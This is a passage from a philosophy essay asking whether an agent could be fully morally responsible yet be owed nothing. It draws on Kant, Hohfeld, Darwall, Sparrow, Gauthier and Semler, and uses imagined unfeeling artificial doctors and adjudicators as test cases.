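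State neutrality may not even favour the machines. Many reasonable citizens believe, some on religious grounds, that a machine without experience is only a thing. If the state taxed them to give such a machine a fair share, they could complain that it was imposing a controversial view of persons on them.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar want a stronger conclusion than neutrality could support. They say that people must give persons the respect they are due, and that a liberal who rejects Rawls could still agree that what matters is rational autonomy rather than the experiences that may accompany it. This is a moral claim close to Mogensen's, so the case for moral standing depends on it and the political argument adds little.

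A sceptic may say that a machine would only imitate the two powers. It might have learned from human writing to give a convincing account of values it doesn't have. This doubt is reasonable about a particular machine, and talking to it might not settle the matter. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar discuss the related worry that a machine wouldn't be the author of values it got from training. They answer that upbringing shapes human values too, and that what matters is being able to revise them. The doubt about imitation doesn't apply to the doctor or Artemis, though, because each is described as really reflecting, judging and acting on its judgements. A sceptic who says that even this is imitation, because nothing is felt, has to show that reflection itself requires feeling.

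There is also a question about whether an account that Rawls designed for human citizens applies to anything else. He could treat the two powers as sufficient because every citizen he had in mind was also mortal, vulnerable and able to suffer. Perhaps the powers ground a claim to respect only in combination with some of these. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar acknowledge many differences between humans and machines. A machine might copy itself a thousand times before an election, and it isn't obvious how many votes the copies should have. Nor is it clear that humans could imagine its position well enough to agree on fair terms with it, or that it would need their cooperation in the first place. They describe four ways to respond to the possibility of such persons:

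- *Revise* Rawls's account by adding that persons must be sentient.
- *Reject* the account and adopt a more controversial theory of persons that excludes these machines.
- *Extend* the rights and duties of human citizens to the machines, with small changes where necessary.
- *Rethink* what persons owe one another when some of them are very unlike the others.

They tentatively favour rethinking, though Lazar briefly defended rejection in 2023. On their view, the differences affect what a machine could claim but not whether it could claim anything. This is right about the copies, since not knowing how many votes to give them is no reason to think that none of them could be wronged. It is less convincing about vulnerability and feeling, which could be part of why people have claims at all. An account of the two powers can't settle this by itself, because every familiar being with those powers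 is also vulnerable and can feel.

If Mogensen is right about autonomy, or Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are right about the two powers, the passer-by wronged the doctor by shutting it in the cupboard, even if nothing is ever good or bad for it. In that case, the doctor is a moral patient with no welfare. A defender of the separation claim must therefore explain why nobody has to respect such an agent's decisions. The explanation must be either that the agent can be responsible for its decisions without being autonomous, or that autonomy counts only in a being that is conscious or can feel.

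## Can a being owe duties and be owed nothing?

The doctor promised to see a patient at nine. If it misses the appointment without good reason, it wrongs her, and she can demand an explanation. Some philosophers think that anyone who must answer to others in this way also has claims on them, even if it has no feelings, welfare or authority over its own life. If they are right, nobody can have duties without rights.

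### Kant's empty class

In *Introduction to the Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant classifies the beings with which humans might have a relation of right and duty. He marks a class *vacat* ("it is empty") when he thinks no such relation exists.

| Class of being | Does the relation exist? | Kant's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Neither rights nor duties | No | Such beings lack reason and can't put us under an obligation |
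| Both rights and duties | Yes | This is the relation of humans to humans |
| Duties but no rights | No | They would be "men without juridical personality, as slaves or bondsmen" |
| Rights but no duties (God) | Not in philosophy alone | God is not an object of possible experience |

The remark about slaves could be a definition or an argument. If "juridical personality" just means the capacity to have rights, Kant is only saying that beings without rights would lack rights. But elsewhere in the work he defines a person as someone to whom we can impute actions, roughly, someone responsible for them. On that definition, anything with duties is a person, so no being could have duties but lack personality. Kant still has to show that every responsible being has rights.

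He comes close to doing so a few paragraphs earlier. All rights and duties, he writes, arise from freedom, and people know that they are free only because the moral law commands them. A being that finds itself under a duty can therefore infer that it is free and has whatever rights freedom brings. But in this argument the rights come from freedom, and duty is only evidence of that freedom. Anyone who doubts that an unfeeling agent's autonomy gives it a claim to respect will also doubt that its freedom gives it rights.

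The law imposed duties on slaves and denied them rights, but they had moral rights all along, which is why slavery was unjust. Slaves therefore aren't an example of the missing class, beings with duties and no rights. Kant also assumes that beings in this class would be human, and the doctor isn't human. His class containing God even counts against the idea that rights and duties must always come together, since he thinks the concept of a being with rights and no duties makes sense and is useful in moral life.

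The table covers only juridical relations, which concern duties that an outside authority could impose by law. Kant treats duties of virtue separately, so a being without juridical rights might still be a moral patient.

### Whose claim goes with a duty?

People often say that there are no duties without rights. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld made this idea precise in *Fundamental Legal Conceptions*. Saying that X has a right that Y stay off X's land is equivalent to saying that Y has a duty to X to stay off it. The right and the duty belong to different people. When a doctor owes a patient confidentiality, the patient has the corresponding right, and the duty gives the doctor no right.

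Hohfeld's terms can describe an agent that has duties and no claims. He says that someone has a *privilege* of doing something if he has no duty not to do it. If the doctor has no claim that the passer-by leave it alone, then, as far as the doctor is concerned, the passer-by has a privilege of locking it in a cupboard. The passer-by may still have a duty to the patients not to do so. The same would be true of everyone else the doctor meets, and each of them could have claims against the doctor even though it had none against them. This description is consistent, but it shows only that the logic of rights allows such a being, which morality might still rule out.

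*Rights Correlativity* separates the further question of whether every duty has a matching right from several others about how duties and rights are related. Darwall (2013), in *Bipolar Obligation*, suggests that people may have an obligation not to destroy beauty wantonly, without owing this to anyone. Even if every duty does have a matching right, that right never belongs to the one who bears the duty.

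Promises are harder to fit into this picture. Someone who makes a promise changes what she owes, and the person she promised can release her. Darwall argues that people can use such powers only if they already have obligations to each other. Extortion gives his view some support. A sailor in a sinking boat who promises a passing captain a fair fee for rescuing him owes the fee, but a merchant who promises a robber money in return for his life owes nothing. Both were desperate, but only the robber violated anyone's rights. If nobody owed the doctor anything, a robber who threatened it wouldn't violate its rights, and a promise he forced out of it would seem to bind it just as the sailor's promise binds him.

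A defender of the separation claim could say that extorted promises don't bind because a practice that rewarded extortion would be bad for everybody. That explanation doesn't require the doctor to have any rights. But it makes the merchant's freedom from the debt depend on what is good for other people, when the obvious reason he owes nothing is what the robber did to him. The defender could instead deny that the doctor can make promises, since it would still have duties it never chose, such as the duty not to injure its patients. But then the doctor would lack a power that competent adults have, which would make it less clear that it was a *full* moral agent.

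### Demands between equals

In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), Darwall tries to show that anyone we can hold to a moral demand shares our authority to make such demands. His *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint* (2007) illustrates the starting point with a man standing on your foot. You could get him to move by making him see that you are in pain. A whimper might be enough, and it would give anyone who could relieve the pain a reason to do so. Or you could demand that he get off. He can accept that demand as valid only if he accepts your authority to make it, and accepts that you may complain if he ignores it.

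Darwall calls the reasons that such demands provide *second-personal*, and he thinks every moral obligation involves them. He imagines someone who treats "never step on people's feet" as the weightiest rule but denies that he answers to anyone for keeping it. In Darwall's view, this person doesn't regard the rule as a moral obligation. So a defender of the separation claim can't rebut the argument by proposing an agent that keeps every moral rule but answers to nobody, because full moral agency includes responsibility.

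A review of the book, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Second-Person Standpoint*, sets out how Darwall gets from demands to equality. Suppose a sergeant orders a private to do ten push-ups:

1. The sergeant assumes that he has the authority to give the private a reason to do them.
2. He assumes that the private can act on that reason, by recognising the authority behind the order.
3. To do this, the private must be able to make the same demand of himself, from a point of view that he and the sergeant share.
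4. So the sergeant assumes that, beneath their ranks, the two of them have equal authority as free and rational agents.

Korsgaard (2007) explains in *Autonomy and the Second Person Within* that, on this argument, a sergeant addresses a private as a person who happens to be a soldier, and may order only what is consistent with the private's dignity as a free and rational being. If the argument works, anyone who makes demands on others must regard them as sources of moral claims.

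Darwall's argument has an advantage over Gewirth's, which at best shows what agents must believe about their own rights. The assumptions in the list must actually be true for a demand to give somebody a reason. A full moral agent is accountable, so some demands do give it reasons, and the assumptions must therefore be true of it.

But they may be true of the doctor without giving it any claims. Suppose it gossips about a patient and she demands an apology. It must be able to see that she is right and to blame itself. This requires the competence to answer her demand, and perhaps a kind of authority over its own conduct. But she doesn't obviously have to assume that the doctor could demand anything from her for its own sake.

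Darwall's distinction between two kinds of authority makes the gap clearer. The patient has *individual* authority over the doctor's promise to her. She alone can release the doctor from it or forgive the doctor for breaking it. Every member of the moral community, including strangers and the doctor itself, has *representative* authority to blame the doctor. Darwall compares this to the difference between a private lawsuit, which only the injured party can bring, and a criminal case, which the state brings on behalf of the people. The argument about the sergeant seems to show at most that the doctor has representative authority. With that authority, the doctor could condemn itself, or a nurse who gossiped, on behalf of everyone. But Darwall holds that an act can be wrong without wronging anyone, so a being's authority to condemn wrongs doesn't imply that others can wrong it.

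In the 3:AM interview *From the Second Person*, Darwall describes modern morality as a system of duties that every moral agent has, deeply connected to rights that every moral agent has. But as the review points out, the link between obligation and accountability leaves open to whom people are accountable and on what terms. For example, they might answer to a God who owes them nothing. Darwall also allows that people may have duties to small children and animals, who owe nothing in return. If some beings can have claims without duties, the concept of duty alone doesn't show that every being with duties must also have claims.

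Darwall can appeal to his view that the moral community demands compliance with principles that nobody could reasonably reject in an idealised agreement among equals. The doctor, as one of the parties, could reject a principle that allowed people to lock it in cupboards. If it objects because its patients need it, the claim belongs to the patients. If it objects for its own sake, it has to explain what is wrong with being locked up, and the natural answers are that this harms it or overrides its decisions. The argument would then depend on interests or autonomy after all.

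A quicker reply is that if the doctor is a party to the agreement, others already owe it principles that it can accept. That is correct, but the doctor must first qualify as a party, and so far its only qualification is that it can understand and apply the rules. A referee can do that, and answer for her mistakes, without being a player. Darwall needs a reason why a being that can hold people to moral rules must also be protected by them.

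### Punishment

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, connects responsibility to moral standing through suffering. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. There was no malfunction, and the aircraft had reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow asks who is to blame. The more the machine makes its own decisions, the less fair it is to blame its programmers or the officer who sent it, so the remaining candidate is the machine. He argues that it can be responsible only if it can suffer:

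1. If a being is morally responsible, it must at least be conceivable to punish it.
2. Nothing counts as punishment unless it can make the being suffer.
3. So every morally responsible being can suffer.

People might dock a machine's wages, lock it up, give it electric shocks or destroy it. Sparrow thinks none of this would be punishment unless the machine really suffered, in a way that made others feel sympathy. If it turned out to be innocent, people would have to feel that they had done it a serious wrong and owed it compensation. On this view, anything fully responsible for its actions also has moral claims on others. Sparrow doubts that machines will ever qualify, but his argument would apply to any possible agent.

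The argument gives the wrong result about the judge who lost all good and bad feelings at fifty. Suppose that at fifty-five she takes a bribe, acquits a man she knows is guilty, and hides the money. Her illness affected neither her understanding nor her control over what she does. On Sparrow's account she isn't responsible, because prison couldn't make her suffer. Most people would say she is as guilty as any other corrupt judge.

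One way to avoid this result is to deny Sparrow's stated assumption that punishment requires suffering. Prison would stop the judge from doing almost everything she had decided to do with her life, which may be enough to make it a punishment. Another way is to deny that a responsible being must be punishable. Sparrow's discussion of child soldiers lends this some support. Children can suffer, but he thinks they aren't fit for punishment because they don't fully understand the moral significance of what they do. Perhaps responsibility depends on understanding, and suffering matters only for deciding what to do to the guilty.

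Sparrow says it is hard to imagine what would follow from holding a machine responsible. Gary Watson's essay *Two Faces of Responsibility* (1996) helps here by distinguishing between judging that an act expresses the agent's own values, and so reflects on her, and holding her to account, which can include sanctions and therefore has to be fair to her. David Shoemaker distinguishes a further kind of responsibility, answerability, which concerns the agent's judgement about her reasons. If she is answerable, it makes sense to ask her why she did one thing instead of another, and to criticise her answer.

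The judge is answerable in this sense. She can explain why she took the money, admit that it was a bad reason for acquitting someone, pay it back, and resign. The victim can demand all of this without wanting her to suffer. If he shouts at her to make her feel ashamed, that won't work, but she is no less responsible. Some forms of praise and blame could be out of place for an agent without feelings, just as a fine is pointless if the offender is bankrupt and a public ceremony is a poor way to thank somebody who hates attention. Semler similarly thinks that an agent without consciousness could be unfit for certain roles in the moral community without being any less a moral agent.

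A defender of Sparrow might say that this leaves the judge with too little responsibility. Semler distinguishes *deontic* moral agents, whose actions can be morally wrong, from *responsible* moral agents, who also deserve praise or blame. Perhaps the judge is now only a deontic agent, and so not a full moral agent. But it would be odd to deny that she is responsible when she knew exactly what she was doing and why it was wrong. The best reason to deny it would be a theory on which responsibility itself requires moral feeling, and a defender with such a theory wouldn't need to mention punishment.

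### Blaming the innocent

If people can blame an agent, they can also blame it falsely. Falsely accusing a human usually wrongs her. If a false accusation wrongs every responsible agent, then every full moral agent is owed something, even if only a fair judgement of its conduct.

Suppose a fire chief accuses the zombie firefighter of starting a warehouse fire and demands an apology, though he knows it is innocent. Nobody else hears, and he plans no penalty. The firefighter points out that it was at the station all night, and the chief says he doesn't care. If the firefighter were human, the chief would be wronging her even if she were too thick-skinned to be upset.

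Alternatively, the chief's accusation might be false but not unjust. A mechanic who blames the fuel pump for an ignition fault is mistaken, but he hasn't been unjust to the pump. The firefighter, unlike the pump, could have been guilty, and the chief is speaking to it. Darwall thinks blame always addresses a demand to somebody and calls for a response, but the chief refuses to let any response count.

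That is certainly a misuse of blame, but a misuse needn't wrong anyone. Darwall gives the example of logic, where people ought not to contradict themselves, but usually nobody has the standing to demand that they don't. The rule against knowingly blaming the innocent might be similar when the innocent party is the firefighter.

The defender of the separation claim can also use Hohfeld's distinctions. Because the firefighter is innocent, it has a privilege of not apologising, which means only that the chief has no right to an apology. If a stranger demands ten pounds that you don't owe him, you don't have to pay, but that doesn't settle whether he wrongs you by asking. Every agent's duties have limits, but those limits alone don't give the agent a claim that others not exaggerate its duties.

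The separation claim is therefore consistent with everything in this case, but many people will find its implications hard to accept. It implies that a court that knowingly convicted the innocent firefighter would fail the public and the owner of the warehouse but would do the firefighter no injustice. If the chief later regretted his false accusation, he could correct the record but couldn't owe the firefighter an apology. Yet if the firefighter had knowingly made the same false accusation against the chief, it would have owed him one. The difference can't be that the chief understands accusations better, because the firefighter understands them just as well. It also can't be that the chief would be hurt, because he might not be.

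The remaining explanation is that the chief can feel or has experiences, even if his feelings and experiences play no part in his complaint. His complaint, like the placid housemate's about the meat in her stew, doesn't seem to depend on feelings. But neither case can prove that an agent without feelings would have a complaint.

### Agreements for mutual advantage

Some philosophers explain moral claims without assuming that anybody deserves fair treatment. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier argues that morality consists of rules that self-interested people would rationally accept because each does better when everyone follows them. Unlike Rawls, he considers only what would benefit each party. He accepts that a morality based on mutual benefit leaves out animals and people who have nothing to contribute.

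The doctor has plenty to contribute, and it keeps its agreements. It can also benefit from them, though less obviously, because Gauthier measures benefit by how well an agreement satisfies a party's preferences, and these don't have to be selfish. Suppose a company offers the doctor antibiotics in return for records of how well they work. Both get more of what they want. If the company takes the records and sends no antibiotics, it has broken an agreement with the doctor, even if this does the doctor no harm. Gauthier also forbids people to improve their own position by making someone else's worse before they bargain. For example, the company may not wreck the doctor's refrigerator to make the doctor accept a higher price.

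On this theory, then, an agent without a welfare can have claims. A critic may say that these claims don't amount to moral standing, because the company has a reason to respect the doctor only as long as it benefits from being the sort of company that keeps agreements. Darwall makes a similar point about the view that people should follow whatever rules would be most useful. Such rules may give the person who received a promise a special right to insist on it, but the underlying moral reason to keep the promise is that the rule is useful. Gauthier could reply that his parties accept limits on what they may do to one another, and keep to them even when they would gain by breaking them. That is more than prudence, though it still leaves out anyone who isn't worth bargaining with.

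The doctor might not be worth bargaining with. It would probably collect the records anyway, because they help it treat its patients. If the company knows this, it can get the records without offering the doctor anything in return. The passer-by doesn't want anything from the doctor, so he has no reason to accept any limit on what he does to it.

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagines creatures that are rational but too weak to resist humans or make their resentment felt. He thinks the laws of humanity would require humans to treat these creatures gently, but humans would owe them no justice. If the creatures also had no feelings or welfare, it is hard to see what the laws of humanity would require either. A society could then contain rational beings to which nobody owed anything.

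On Gauthier's theory, however, these creatures wouldn't normally have duties. His rules bind people because they benefit from a system in which others also keep the rules, and nobody has a reason to join a system that would only burden them. A being outside the agreement would have neither the duties nor the claims that come with it, so it couldn't be an agent-only being.

The doctor is an exception because it cares about what happens to other people. It might rationally agree to treat a town's residents for nothing in return, since it wants them to recover. It would then have duties to them under the agreement and no claims against them. A human volunteer can make the same offer, but she still has claims under all the other agreements that protect her. The doctor would have no such claims unless it had asked for them, which it might never do if it wants nothing for itself.

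## Can a full moral agent without moral standing be described?

A doctor who has duties to everyone in a town but no claims on any of them would be a full moral agent without moral standing only if Gauthier is right about where claims come from. On a theory that bases standing on autonomy, the same doctor is a moral patient. A convincing example would be a full moral agent that has no moral standing under any plausible theory. Several philosophers think that agents without standing are possible or even likely, but their examples do not meet this test.

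### Arguments that agents need not be patients

Tollon argues that a being can be a moral agent without being a moral patient. His main reason is that when people guess whether another creature can feel, they never find out whether they were right, and he thinks they often guess badly. Fish use tools and cooperate, for example, but people find it hard to sympathise with them because they have no audible cries or familiar facial expressions. He concludes that we shouldn't decide who is a moral agent by looking for inner feelings. If a self-driving car injures somebody, we can ask whether the car is responsible without first asking whether we owe it anything.

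This is reasonable advice about which question to ask first, but it doesn't show that the answers are independent. A child can see that a triangle has three equal sides before learning that its angles must be equal too. The point about evidence also counts against anyone who claims to have found a moral agent without standing. If standing depends on feeling, and nobody can check whether a machine feels, then nobody can check that it lacks standing.

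Tollon doesn't develop a theory of standing, and one test he mentions as a possible starting point favours the view that full moral agency entails moral patiency. A machine passes this Moral Turing Test, which he takes from Gerdes and Øhrstrøm, if it behaves at least as well as human society normally expects. He says that a machine that passes can be worthy of moral consideration. If passing were enough, every well-behaved moral agent would be a moral patient, so only a badly behaved one could lack moral standing.

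Jang (2023), in *Can AI Systems Be Moral Agents Without Being Moral Patients?*, questions the assumption that moral agency is harder to attain than moral patiency. Some AI systems may become moral agents long before they become moral patients, so for a time there could be artificial moral agents to whom nobody owes anything. Even one such system would refute the entailment claim, however short that period was.

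The idea that moral agency requires more than moral patiency comes from comparing humans with other animals, which can suffer but can't deliberate about morality. A machine might develop these abilities in a different order, so Jang is right that the comparison proves little. But whether the machine would lack moral standing depends on what patiency requires. If it requires the capacity to feel, a machine could reason about morality and still lack standing. A machine that is a full moral agent may already be a moral patient, however, if governing oneself by reasons is enough.

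Formosa and colleagues describe a candidate in more detail, using the philosopher James Moor's four levels of ethical machine. They illustrate the lower levels with toasters. A toaster that burns people has ethical effects, and one with a warning light has safety built into its design. An *explicit ethical agent* would turn on the light because it had deliberated and concluded that it ought to warn people. A *full ethical agent* would also have consciousness, intentionality and free will.

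Their candidate is an explicit ethical agent that can handle a wide range of unfamiliar cases, perhaps because its builders combined learning from examples with general ethical principles. It weighs competing considerations but is not conscious. If standing requires consciousness, as they suggest but don't defend at length, nobody owes it anything. But they claim only that it has "limited" moral agency.

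They set full ethical agents aside because many people doubt that conscious AI is possible. But Moor's top level includes consciousness by definition, so this also sets aside a machine that has intentionality and free will and lacks only consciousness. The separation claim depends on such a machine. Their account of autonomy suggests why the machine would be a harder case. They say that a fully autonomous agent sets its own goals, chooses among worthwhile options, and examines and revises its values, and that people may regard such agency as deserving respect. So the more their candidate resembled a full moral agent, the more reason there might be to think that people owed it something.

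### Removing consciousness and self-regarding desires

Suppose a woman settles disputes between landlords and tenants. She enjoys the work, hopes for promotion, and would resign if she came to think the system unjust. Nearly every theory counts her as both a full moral agent and a moral patient. One way to look for a being that is an agent but not a patient is to remove the features that might give her moral standing, one at a time, and see whether what remains is still a full moral agent.

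Suppose first that we remove the adjudicator's consciousness. It still notices when a nervous tenant has left something out, weighs the evidence, and explains its rulings. It also plans to clear the backlog by spring and then write a guide to the law on deposits. If Semler is right that moral agency doesn't need consciousness, the adjudicator is still a full moral agent, although it may not fully understand why pain is bad.

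An agent without consciousness has no moral standing under theories that require sentience or consciousness. It has standing under desire-fulfilment theories, unless they count only desires that involve affect, and under theories based on autonomy, unless autonomy requires consciousness.

Other theories might also give it moral standing. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) discusses an imaginary AI system, Antony, who might be a moral patient without consciousness because he has the potential to perfect his capacities, a kind of self-consciousness that involves no experience, or access consciousness. Semler thinks that every moral agent needs access consciousness, so if access consciousness is enough for standing, every agent that meets her conditions is a patient. But it is hard to see why it would be enough by itself. A system could have information available for reasoning and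 still want nothing and choose nothing, in which case nobody could help, thwart or overrule it.

We next remove the adjudicator's desires about itself. It now wants to keep its post, and even to go on existing, only so that landlords and tenants get what they are entitled to. Like the doctor in the cupboard, it wants nothing for itself but is no less responsible for what it does. Desire theories differ on whether it has a welfare, but on autonomy-based accounts it has as much moral standing as before.

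But if the adjudicator has no desires about itself at all, it can't want to keep *its own* promises. It can only want promises in general to be kept. Suppose it has promised a tenant to keep her new address secret, and a landlord says he will break two similar promises unless it tells him where she lives. If the adjudicator cares only about how many promises are broken, and believes him, it will tell him. Some consequentialists would approve, but most people think that making a promise gives you a special reason to keep it. An adjudicator that couldn't act on this reason would lack an ability that competent adults have.

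A Kantian might say that such an agent could judge that it must keep its promise, and keep it, without any prior desire to do so. But then keeping its own promise is one of its aims, and that aim is about itself. So a full moral agent probably has at least one self-regarding aim, to do its own duty, and on some desire theories achieving that aim is good for the agent.

### Removing lasting goals

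The adjudicator might have goals only while a case is open. A clerk turns it on, and it reads the file, tries to decide fairly, explains its decision and stops.

The adjudicator can have lasting goals even if it is often turned off. A human judge in a dreamless sleep still wants to finish her backlog, in the sense that she will get on with it when she wakes. Likewise, if the adjudicator is disposed to be fair whenever the clerk turns it on, it has a lasting goal even while it is off. To have no lasting goals, it would have to carry no commitment from one case to the next and acquire its purpose again each time.

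Such an adjudicator is probably not a full moral agent. It can weigh reasons during a case, but it can't promise on Monday to reconsider a ruling on Friday, because it can't keep an intention until then. Suppose a tenant discovers in May that the adjudicator ignored her evidence in March. When the clerk turns it on, it can read the record and agree that the decision was unfair, but it can't resolve to be more careful in future. Whether it should accept the blame is also unclear, since it resembles a new employee reading a predecessor's notes.

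Howells-Whitaker and Lazar raise a related doubt in *Artificial Persons*. Rawls thinks of the two moral powers as capacities that people exercise over a complete life. A being that existed for only a few minutes could feel pain, but Howells-Whitaker and Lazar aren't sure it makes sense to call it a person.

They also describe a being that is close to agent-only. It has a sense of justice but no ends of its own, and nobody would owe it a justification. They add that it might still have interests, as animals do, and so have a claim to compassion. If it felt nothing and wanted nothing, it presumably wouldn't have that claim either.

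But it is hard to imagine an agent that has a sense of justice and no ends. On Rawls's account, a sense of justice includes an effective desire to act from just principles. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar allow that relieving other people's suffering can be someone's conception of the good, and it isn't obvious why acting justly couldn't be one too. While a case is open, the adjudicator has the end of acting justly, and the landlord can obstruct it by slipping a forged receipt into the file.

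On Fix's account in *The Unity of the Moral Domain*, one short-lived end may be enough for moral standing. Richard Arneson had imagined a being that sets only a few ends and makes only a few simple choices in its whole life, and he denied that it had the status of a person. Fix replies that if this being decides to have lunch, anyone who steals its fries and spits in its soup wrongs it.

Fix thinks that morality exists to let people live together independently, each having a say in how others interact with them. People exercise this independence through practical reason, the capacity to set and pursue ends with an understanding of why they are worth pursuing. Any being that possesses practical reason is a moral patient, even if, like a baby, it hasn't yet developed the capacity. Moral agents have developed it far enough to act on their understanding of moral standards, so every moral agent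 is also a moral patient. On this view, the landlord wrongs the adjudicator as well as the tenant when he forges the receipt.

The lunch example doesn't show this by itself, because most readers will imagine someone who is hungry and disgusted by what has happened to her soup. Fix also tests his theory against the known moral agents and patients, which he takes to be humans and other animals. A theory could fit all of them and still be wrong about an agent with practical reason and no feelings. If he is right, though, an adjudicator with only brief goals still has moral standing for as long as it is an agent.

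### Removing self-government

Finally, suppose the adjudicator can't govern itself. Its builders gave it a rule that favours landlords whenever the evidence is evenly balanced, and it can't ask whether the rule is fair. It therefore no longer has moral standing on the basis of autonomy. At most it has a brief desire to settle each case correctly, and satisfying that desire would benefit it only on the most permissive desire theories.

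The adjudicator is very close to a being that nobody owes anything, but it no longer looks like a full moral agent. Its rulings may be unjust, so it might still be what Semler calls a deontic moral agent, whose actions can be wrong. But a human judge would have a strong excuse if someone had implanted the same rule in her mind and made her unable to question it. The natural people to blame for the adjudicator's rulings are its builders.

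However, being unable to *change* one's values isn't always an excuse. A woman who could never bring herself to torture a prisoner still deserves credit for refusing if she has thought about cruelty and stands by her refusal. Suppose the adjudicator can examine its standards in the same way. It considers the objections, answers them well, and accepts the standards, although its builders made sure it would never give them up. It seems to understand what it is doing and to act for reasons it accepts, so perhaps it is responsible for its rulings.

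This version fails Mogensen's condition about an agent's history, so it offers the best chance of separating responsibility from the kind of autonomy that deserves respect. But an agent might be autonomous without meeting that condition. A woman who grew up in a closed sect may hold beliefs that she can never give up. People who overrode all her decisions on the ground that they weren't really hers would still seem to wrong her. She has feelings, so we can't infer from her case what people would owe the adjudicator, but it suggests that someone's decisions can deserve respect even if she didn't choose her values freely.

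### What remains at each stage

Two useful comparisons for the adjudicator are a conscious being that never feels pleasure or pain and a god that nothing can affect. The conscious being lacks sentience, but its consciousness may still give it standing. Formosa and colleagues suggest that, because it rationally endorses its interests, it could consciously register that someone had frustrated them, even though this wouldn't feel bad.

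A god that nothing can affect, like Aristotle's, might have moral standing on every theory. It could be conscious and permanently happy. If it also wanted people not to kill one another, each murder would frustrate that desire without changing the god.

| Being | Full moral agent? | Standing from sentience | Standing from consciousness | Standing from desire-fulfilment | Standing from autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
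| Unconscious reasoner with lasting goals | Yes, if agency doesn't need consciousness | No | No | Yes, unless the desires must involve affect | Yes, unless autonomy needs consciousness |
| Unconscious reasoner with only other-regarding goals | Yes, on the same condition | No | No | Disputed | Yes, unless autonomy needs consciousness |
| Unconscious judge of cases with no goals between them | Doubtful | No | No | At most during a case | At most during a case |
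| The same judge without self-government | Probably not | No | No | At most during a case | No |
| Conscious being without pleasure or pain | Yes, if agency doesn't need feeling | No | Yes | Yes, unless the desires must involve affect | Yes |
| Unaffectable god | Yes, if it acts for moral reasons | Yes, if it can be happy | Yes, if it has experiences | Yes, if it wants anything that others can affect | Yes |

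### A dilemma and a reply

These results suggest that a full moral agent without moral standing is hard to describe, because whatever removes the being's standing may also remove its full agency. If the being governs itself by reasons, its autonomy seems to give it a claim to respect. If it doesn't, it probably isn't responsible enough to be a full moral agent.

The dilemma works only if responsibility and respect require the same kind of self-government, and they might not. Responsibility for a ruling could require only that the adjudicator understood and accepted the reasons for it, while a claim to respect could also require the freedom to develop different values. The adjudicator whose builders permanently fixed its values might then be an agent-only being. Anyone defending this view would have to explain why that extra freedom matters so much more for respect than for blame.

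Someone who ties standing to sentience can reply more simply that autonomy makes a being answerable for its decisions but gives nobody a reason to respect those decisions for the being's own sake. On this view, the adjudicator lost its standing when it lost consciousness, and nothing else had to be removed. Even if it had ambitions, kept its promises, revised its values and was fully responsible for its rulings, nobody would owe it anything. Someone who thinks standing requires consciousness, but not necessarily sentience, can give the same reply.

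On this reply, feeling decides whether a being is a moral patient but isn't essential to being a moral agent. These claims are consistent, because what makes a being worth protecting need not be what enables it to protect others. But many of the reasons for thinking that sentience matters morally also seem to suggest that an unfeeling being couldn't understand morality. If that is true, the adjudicator stopped being a full moral agent when it lost its standing, and the example fails.

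### Living with agents that nobody can wrong

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)*, imagines artificial moral agents that have every capacity moral agency requires but are not conscious. She asks whether people should care if one of these agents makes a moral decision instead of a human. If two human doctors are equally skilled and equally good at moral reasoning, there seems to be no reason to prefer either, so preferring a human to an equally capable machine might look like prejudice in favour of our own species. Semler argues that this preference is sometimes justified, because some decisions call for more than moral agency.

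In the chapter of her thesis with the same title, Semler relies on two differences between these agents and humans. The agents lack moral standing, and they don't feel guilt, sympathy or regret. They can at most recognise that they did wrong and act accordingly. She assumes that standing requires consciousness, and notes that some philosophers, especially Kantians, may deny that an agent without standing is possible. Even if they are right, the difference in feeling remains.

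Semler accepts some drastic consequences of the difference in standing. An artificial agent would have to sacrifice itself to prevent even a minor violation of a human's rights, unless other humans needed it. People could destroy it whenever it did something wrong. They could also punish it in advance, or for something it hadn't done, if this had good results.

This follows from her assumption, but it fits awkwardly with treating the agents as fully responsible. Punishing someone for an act normally involves believing that they did it. If people can properly "punish" an agent they know is innocent, the word seems to mean little more than maintenance.

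Semler contrasts two decisions. In one, Mel's car has broken down, and she asks a mechanic to move her up the queue so she can get home to her sick cat. The mechanic has to weigh her request against the claims of other customers. In the other, a military commander must decide whether to send a soldier, Eleanor, on a mission that might kill her. Both decisions need a competent moral agent, but an artificial mechanic would be acceptable, while Semler thinks there is reason to want a human commander.

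One reason concerns relationships. The agent would owe Eleanor things that she didn't owe it, so they couldn't be equals. Semler argues that this inequality limits what kind of relationship is possible, though people can have good relationships with unequal duties, as adults and children do. The agent's lack of feeling limits it further. If Bert only pretends to love Ernie, their relationship isn't what Ernie thinks it is, however convincing Bert's behaviour is. Soldiers in a unit need to trust one another and feel that they are facing danger together, and an unfeeling commander couldn't share that feeling.

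The other reason concerns responsibility. If an artificial commander's reckless order kills Eleanor, the commander can explain its decision, admit that it was wrong, and change how it makes such decisions. Semler thinks people also want the commander to feel the weight of her death and live with it. Mel needs much less from a mechanic who treats her unfairly, and compensation might be enough.

Semler is firmest about juries. Defendants are supposed to be judged by their peers, even if unfeeling jurors might be admirably impartial. She also draws on an argument by Brennan-Marquez and Henderson that some decisions are legitimate only if the people who make them could be subject to such decisions themselves. In her view, an artificial juror couldn't meet this condition, because it isn't subject to the judgements it would impose. Somewhat similarly, even philosophers who count companies as moral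 agents don't expect them to sit on juries.

An artificial agent that was responsible for its actions could stand trial, however, so in one sense it could change places with the defendant. But on Semler's assumption, it couldn't suffer an injustice there. This seems relevant, because a juror whom no verdict could wrong would have nothing to fear for itself from a careless standard of proof.

If the agent does have standing, her argument about juries has to rest mainly on its lack of feeling, which is a weaker basis. The judge who lost all good and bad feelings at fifty couldn't feel guilty about a wrongful conviction either, but few people would say that this stopped her from being a defendant's peer or that it should bar her from serving on a jury.

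The argument from feeling is more convincing when applied to some doctors. Semler thinks an artificial doctor would be fine for a screening or a single appointment if it was as good as a human at medicine and moral reasoning. But someone facing years of treatment might reasonably want a doctor who can feel how serious her situation is, even if the medical advice would be the same. Semler is open to the idea that the answer sometimes depends on what the patient values. One person might want a human doctor even for a single visit, while another might be happy with an artificial one for years.
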